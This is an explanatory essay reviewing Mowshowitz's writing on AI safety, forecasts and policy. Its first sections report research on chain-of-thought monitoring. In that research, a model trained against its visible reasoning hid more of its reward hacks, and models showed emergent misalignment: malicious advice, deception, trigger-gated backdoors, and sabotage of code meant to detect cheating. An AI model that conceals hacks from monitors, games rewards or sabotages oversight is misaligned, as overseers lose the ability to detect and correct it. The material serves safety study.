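Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in the standard design, any long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, though people may not be able to understand it.

Long's *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes Mowshowitz's rule for protecting this evidence. Under this rule, developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method it used or on whatever they use to inspect that method. He calls training on either of these "The Most Forbidden Technique", because a model penalized for suspicious thoughts can learn to hide them. He worried that amplified oversight would break the rule, since it uses a model's reasons to judge an output and then trains the model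 on that judgment. Shah and colleagues had also warned that training against a monitor could lead an AI system to hide bad behaviour.

Google later broke the rule by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), who had both helped write the 2025 plan, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any product. During training, the model's use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

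If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, as hidden hacks rose from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Anyone judging by the model's language would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the most likely cause. One small run is limited evidence, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks. But the change was in the direction Mowshowitz had predicted, and Dragan and Popa gave it as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

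### Emergent misalignment

Training can also change much more than its designers intend. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Mowshowitz reviewed an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues had published in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without telling the user. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave malicious advice, deceived people and said that AI should enslave humanity. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

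The researchers had found it by accident. In an earlier project, they had asked models trained this way whether they were aligned with human values, and the models gave themselves low scores. The team then checked whether the low scores were accurate. Before publishing, they also surveyed researchers who had not seen the results, and most found them highly surprising.

The effect was inconsistent. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and about 6% of the time on a wider set chosen in advance. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers about half the time.

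In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. A model trained to write insecure code only in response to a trigger was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have missed the problem. Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, also produced some misalignment.

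Mowshowitz explains all this by anti-normativity, a term he took from earlier writers for doing the wrong thing because it is wrong. People sometimes do this to prove their loyalty to a group, or to show that they care only about winning. He thinks the model similarly learned, from writing bad code, to do whatever people disapprove of. This would explain why it makes such a difference when the code is requested for a security class, since supplying insecure code is then the right thing to do. He doubts the alternative explanation that GPT-4o had reversed the particular rules OpenAI taught it, because OpenAI had presumably never taught it to avoid the number 666, and because it didn't seem to lose habits that were neither good nor bad.

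Later work mostly supports the idea of a general lesson. Anna Soligo and her collaborators found that a model trained on bad medical advice becomes bad in general more easily than it becomes bad only at medicine. To get the narrow result, they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside a misaligned GPT-4o that was linked to morally dubious characters, and they could strengthen or weaken it to control the misalignment. That fits a suggestion Mowshowitz had quoted from others, that the model adopts a persona, a little better than his own expectation that it would draw on many villains.

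Yudkowsky called the experiment possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If a model's good qualities are tangled together, strengthening one strengthens the rest, and developers can push current methods further before those methods fail. He didn't expect this to change the final outcome, because he thought a superintelligent system would untangle its values.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who also co-wrote the company's plan, thought it was bad news. He already believed that good training generalizes well, so what was new to him was that a small, narrow dataset could spoil a model in ways nobody expected. Mowshowitz leaned towards Yudkowsky's view, because he thinks the most likely way to succeed is to make AI generally virtuous and build from there. But he admitted that people could turn an open-weights model evil, deliberately or by accident.

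Yudkowsky and Turner barely disagree about the facts, and later evidence supports both. OpenAI's researchers restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by training it on a few hundred good examples. But in November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which had learned to cheat on its programming tasks also became broadly misaligned, and sometimes sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. Reward hacking is common in ordinary training, so Turner's worry is a practical one. Anthropic's remedy resembles the security class example. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it kept cheating, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

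As a follow-up, Mowshowitz most wanted to see the experiment repeated on a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. When he asked Claude how likely the effect was to appear there, the answer was 85%. Betley and colleagues later found it in a base model, which is further evidence that the effect is not just a model reversing its safety training.

Mowshowitz predicted that stronger models would show more of the effect, up to a peak, after which they would be precise enough to learn only the narrow lesson. The first part has some support. In an updated version of their paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported a rate of about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. But Soligo's group produced the effect in models with only half a billion parameters by training them on bad advice instead of bad code, so the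 training data may matter as much as the strength of the model. None of these results tests the predicted peak.

The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Betley's team had another AI model grade the answers, counted those below a chosen score as misaligned, and discarded incoherent ones. Soligo's group found that about a third of the answers from an open model trained on insecure code were incoherent, so the results depend heavily on the grader's judgment. The choice of questions matters even more, as the gap between GPT-4o's two scores shows, and neither score measures how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

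## What did he say about the AI race, forecasts and policy?

### DeepSeek r1 and open weights

A company's safety plan protects people less if a rival can release an equally capable model without one. This became a pressing issue in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's o1, with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, Mowshowitz rated the model slightly below o1 but thought its price was unbeatable. He also liked that he could read its chain of thought, which he often found more useful than the answer.

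DeepSeek charged about $0.55 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $2.19 per million output tokens for r1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, about 27 times as much, so DeepSeek's claim of "30 times cheaper" was roughly right. Mowshowitz reduced this to about 10 times for people who want only the final answer, because DeepSeek also bills for the reasoning, which made up most of the output. This was a mistake because, as a reader pointed out, OpenAI bills for o1's hidden reasoning too, so the adjustment largely cancels out. In one set of planning puzzles, r1 matched o1-preview, an early version of o1, at about a twenty-first of the cost.

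The training cost mattered more to his argument. DeepSeek had trained its existing base model, v3, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. An experimental version learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples. Mowshowitz accepted Claude's estimate that this training had cost $2 million to $3 million in computing. He concluded that anyone who releases the weights of a strong base model is in effect releasing a reasoning model too, because many groups could afford to convert it. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* a computing cost of only about $294,000, which strengthens his point. However, the company had published almost nothing about the problems it trained on, so a group copying the method would have to create its own.

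He argued against open weights because nobody can recall a model after release and users can cheaply strip out its safety training. He took it for granted that some would then use the model for terrorism, or tell it to improve itself or take over the world. He also expected competition between users of such models to lead to the same gradual disempowerment he feared from companies' own systems. He thought the only defence that currently worked was the models' inability to do the worst things yet.

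Defenders of open models answer that a release should be judged by how much harm it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that critics should compare an open model with what people can already do using closed models and the internet, and that most studies of misuse had not done so. This is a good answer for r1, and Mowshowitz guessed that society would muddle through that release. It is less helpful for a future model that gives users a dangerous new ability, because the added harm might be very large.

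Dan Hendrycks, the xAI adviser, wrote that China had "roughly caught up" and that any strategy relying on a lasting American lead was fragile. Mowshowitz agreed that such a strategy was fragile but denied that China had caught up, since r1 was not as good as o1 and OpenAI had already announced o3. He still wanted talks with China and more openness from the big laboratories, and he admitted that readers should be suspicious of this advice because r1 had barely changed it.

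Late-2026 estimates support him on both points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer gap in hacking ability. So China's open models have not caught up, but if a closed model gains a dangerous skill, the world may have only months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

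### AI 2027 and other forecasts

How much a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes a scenario of extremely fast progress. A fictional American company automates its programming and then its research, starting a loop of recursive self-improvement in which AI systems help build better ones, which speed up the next round. Superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. In one ending it kills everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to prevent this. Mowshowitz wrote two posts about the scenario that month, one on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander, and one collecting other people's responses.

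In June, titotal, a physicist who writes under that name, published a long critique of the model behind the dates. The model used the length of software task that an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the total time for all the doublings is

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

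If the first doubling took five months, AI could complete tasks of unlimited length after 50 months, whether it started with one-minute or one-day tasks. The early date therefore comes in large part from the choice of curve, and titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave much support for it. The authors chose it because they thought longer tasks should add fewer new difficulties, since someone who can manage a one-year project already has most of the skills for a two-year one.

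In *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz thanked the critic, titotal, for careful work and noted that the forecasters were already moving their dates back a little. But he thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. He also said that most other forecasts would fail sooner under the same scrutiny, and that nobody had produced a better one.

Readers on LessWrong argued over whether he was holding the critic and the authors to the same standard. The complaint that he wasn't has some merit. Other forecasts are weak, which is a reason to respect the authors' effort but doesn't make their curve more likely to be right. A critic can also show that a model is unreliable without offering a better one.

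The authors' forecasts have since moved later, then earlier. At the end of 2025, they published a new model that predicted coding would be fully automated in the early 2030s. Then the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The original date now looks much more plausible than it did a year ago, but because this evidence is new, it doesn't answer titotal's objections to the original model.

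Mowshowitz also reviewed Patel's interviews with two researchers who doubted that language models would soon lead to AGI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error, called language models a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience, but Mowshowitz was not persuaded. Andrej Karpathy expected AGI to take about a decade and to leave economic growth near its usual 2% a year. Mowshowitz thought a decade was still a short time to prepare, and he found the growth prediction implausible for AI that capable.

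### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that if anyone ever builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die.

They argue first that a very intelligent mind can want almost anything. Developers don't choose an AI's goals directly but reward success in training, which produces a collection of drives that happened to lead to success there. Natural selection similarly rewarded people only for having surviving descendants, yet people enjoy sweet food and use contraception. A superintelligence would pursue its own strange goals, and keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to achieve them. Experiments on weaker systems would be a poor guide to controlling it, and there would be no second attempt.

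In his *Book Review*, Mowshowitz accepted nearly all of this but would add "probably" before "dies". He called it the best treatment of the subject he had seen for a general audience. He disagreed with the authors' account of intelligence as predicting the world and steering it towards a goal. He wrote that most people steer much less than that and mostly follow habits, though he expected a sufficiently advanced mind to steer all the time.

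He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about what to do next. They want a worldwide ban on developing more powerful AI. International inspectors would monitor any collection of more than about eight of the best 2024 chips, and treaty members would be prepared to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Mowshowitz was not convinced that this is the only way to survive. He wanted governments to start building the ability to agree on such a treaty and enforce it, in case they need to. If death were certain without a ban, almost any ban would be justified, but someone who thinks death is only probable, and sees a real chance of success without a ban, has more reason to wait and learn.

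Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review, names Mowshowitz and Alexander among the writers who recommended the book to general readers while doubting parts of it. The reviewer thought the details mattered too much to recommend it despite such doubts, and argued that the book relies on a sudden explosion in AI's intelligence that its authors barely defend. If AI improves gradually, people can study each generation and correct their mistakes before building the next. The reviewer also reported that more mainstream safety organizations see MIRI as rejecting valuable work in favour of policies that nobody could implement and would wreck the economy.

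In his review, Mowshowitz notes that the explosion in the book's fictional disaster comes after people have already lost control. But he also writes that for the story to get that far, many copies of one AI must work together, gain a large lead over other systems, and meet no effective organized response. These steps are less likely if capable rivals and careful monitoring develop alongside that AI. Mowshowitz replies that competition between superintelligences would be bad for people too, which is a separate argument from the one in the story.

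### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* describes it as a 23-page document by senior Trump officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz judged the plan's proposals separately from its rhetoric. He thought the proposals were far better than he had expected, and that their main fault was what they left out.

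He welcomed money for research on understanding and controlling AI, and a role for government scientists in testing leading models for national security risks. He also praised the proposals for stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports and for checks on who orders synthetic DNA. He was less happy about energy, because the administration left out solar power. He often thought the measures were too weak for their purpose.

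Two proposals worried him. The first was that the government should buy only AI free from "ideological bias", a rule officials might use to impose their own views. An executive order published alongside the plan largely reassured him, because it applied only to government purchases and let companies comply by disclosing how they had instructed their models. The second was to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. This could be harmless or could discourage almost any state regulation, depending on how officials interpreted "burdensome".

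Mowshowitz disliked the plan's rhetoric, which presents AI as a race America must win and promises a golden age if it does. The plan never mentions AGI, superintelligence or the danger of losing control. He was willing to put up with this because he thought the sensible precautions were much the same whether the chance of success was 90% or 10%.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, strongly disagreed. In the discussion under *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, he called the plan close to the worst policy work he had seen. He argued that most of the proposals were vague and had no legal force, so officials would interpret them in the spirit of the rhetoric and drop any that conflicted with it. He also thought that more American chip factories would make a future international agreement harder by removing the single bottleneck in chip production. Mowshowitz replied that the plan could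 hardly have been better given who had to approve it. After talking with Habryka, he conceded that he should have said more clearly how terrible he found the rhetoric and the administration's wider policy. Another reader urged Mowshowitz to ignore the politics and stick to the details, where he had more to contribute.

Events have partly supported Habryka. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to China, which fits badly with the export controls Mowshowitz had praised. The same week, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatening some states' federal funding. Mowshowitz had warned about federal action against state AI laws, but his verdict of "pretty good" depended on officials carrying out the parts he liked.

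### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a company to raise money. It capped investors' profits, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, the company removed the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a business that can weigh a public mission alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. It also received the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

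Mowshowitz was furious. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, he estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly over $500 billion. He cites an estimate by the columnist Matt Levine that the old cap would have given investors about $272 billion in total. As a simplified illustration, suppose investors receive that amount first and OpenAI is worth *V* billion dollars altogether. Ignoring the right to extra shares, the nonprofit's loss is

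(V − 272) − 0.26V = 0.74V − 272

This comes to about $98 billion if OpenAI is worth $500 billion, its valuation at the time, and $468 billion if it is worth $1 trillion. Mowshowitz thought Levine's figure was too low, and a higher one would reduce the loss. But he also thought most of OpenAI's possible profits lay in futures where it became far more valuable than that, in which the nonprofit would lose much more.

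OpenAI argued that the Foundation would become one of the best-resourced charities in the world and was positioned to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success. Defenders also argued that investors would not keep funding a company with capped profits. One of Mowshowitz's readers thought that without the change, the whole of OpenAI would have been worth less than the nonprofit's 26% stake. The reader's argument also works with a smaller loss of value. In the same simplified example, the nonprofit breaks even at a valuation of $500 billion if OpenAI would otherwise have been worth $402 billion. Mowshowitz answered that OpenAI could have offered uncapped shares to new investors without lifting the cap for old ones. His reply is strong, and it makes the size of the gift to existing investors hard to justify. But the attorneys general of California and Delaware had both let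 the deal proceed, so "theft" is his moral judgment rather than a legal finding.

He was much happier about the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company. California's attorney general announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release without giving a formal reason. Mowshowitz thought these powers would matter more than the money if they lasted, but he doubted they would, because the two boards had the same members and he considered them captured by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

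The deal has survived so far. In May 2026, a jury rejected Elon Musk's $150 billion lawsuit over OpenAI's change of direction (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). AP (2026) reported in June that the company had filed preliminary papers to sell shares to the public. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special class of share lets the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sells its whole 26%. The Foundation could therefore raise cash without losing control, but this could also leave a charity with no financial stake in charge of a huge public company.

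Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on a tax filing that valued the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it had received its new stake two months before the year ended. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the Foundation had since approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. Mowshowitz had feared that much of its spending would go to buying OpenAI's services, but these totals don't show where the money went.

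*OpenAI Report Card*, a review of the deal's first year by its critics, adds evidence for his doubts about the board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. The agreement with California required at least two who did not, and the second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics also point to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and two other OpenAI leaders own shares. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not the intent behind them.
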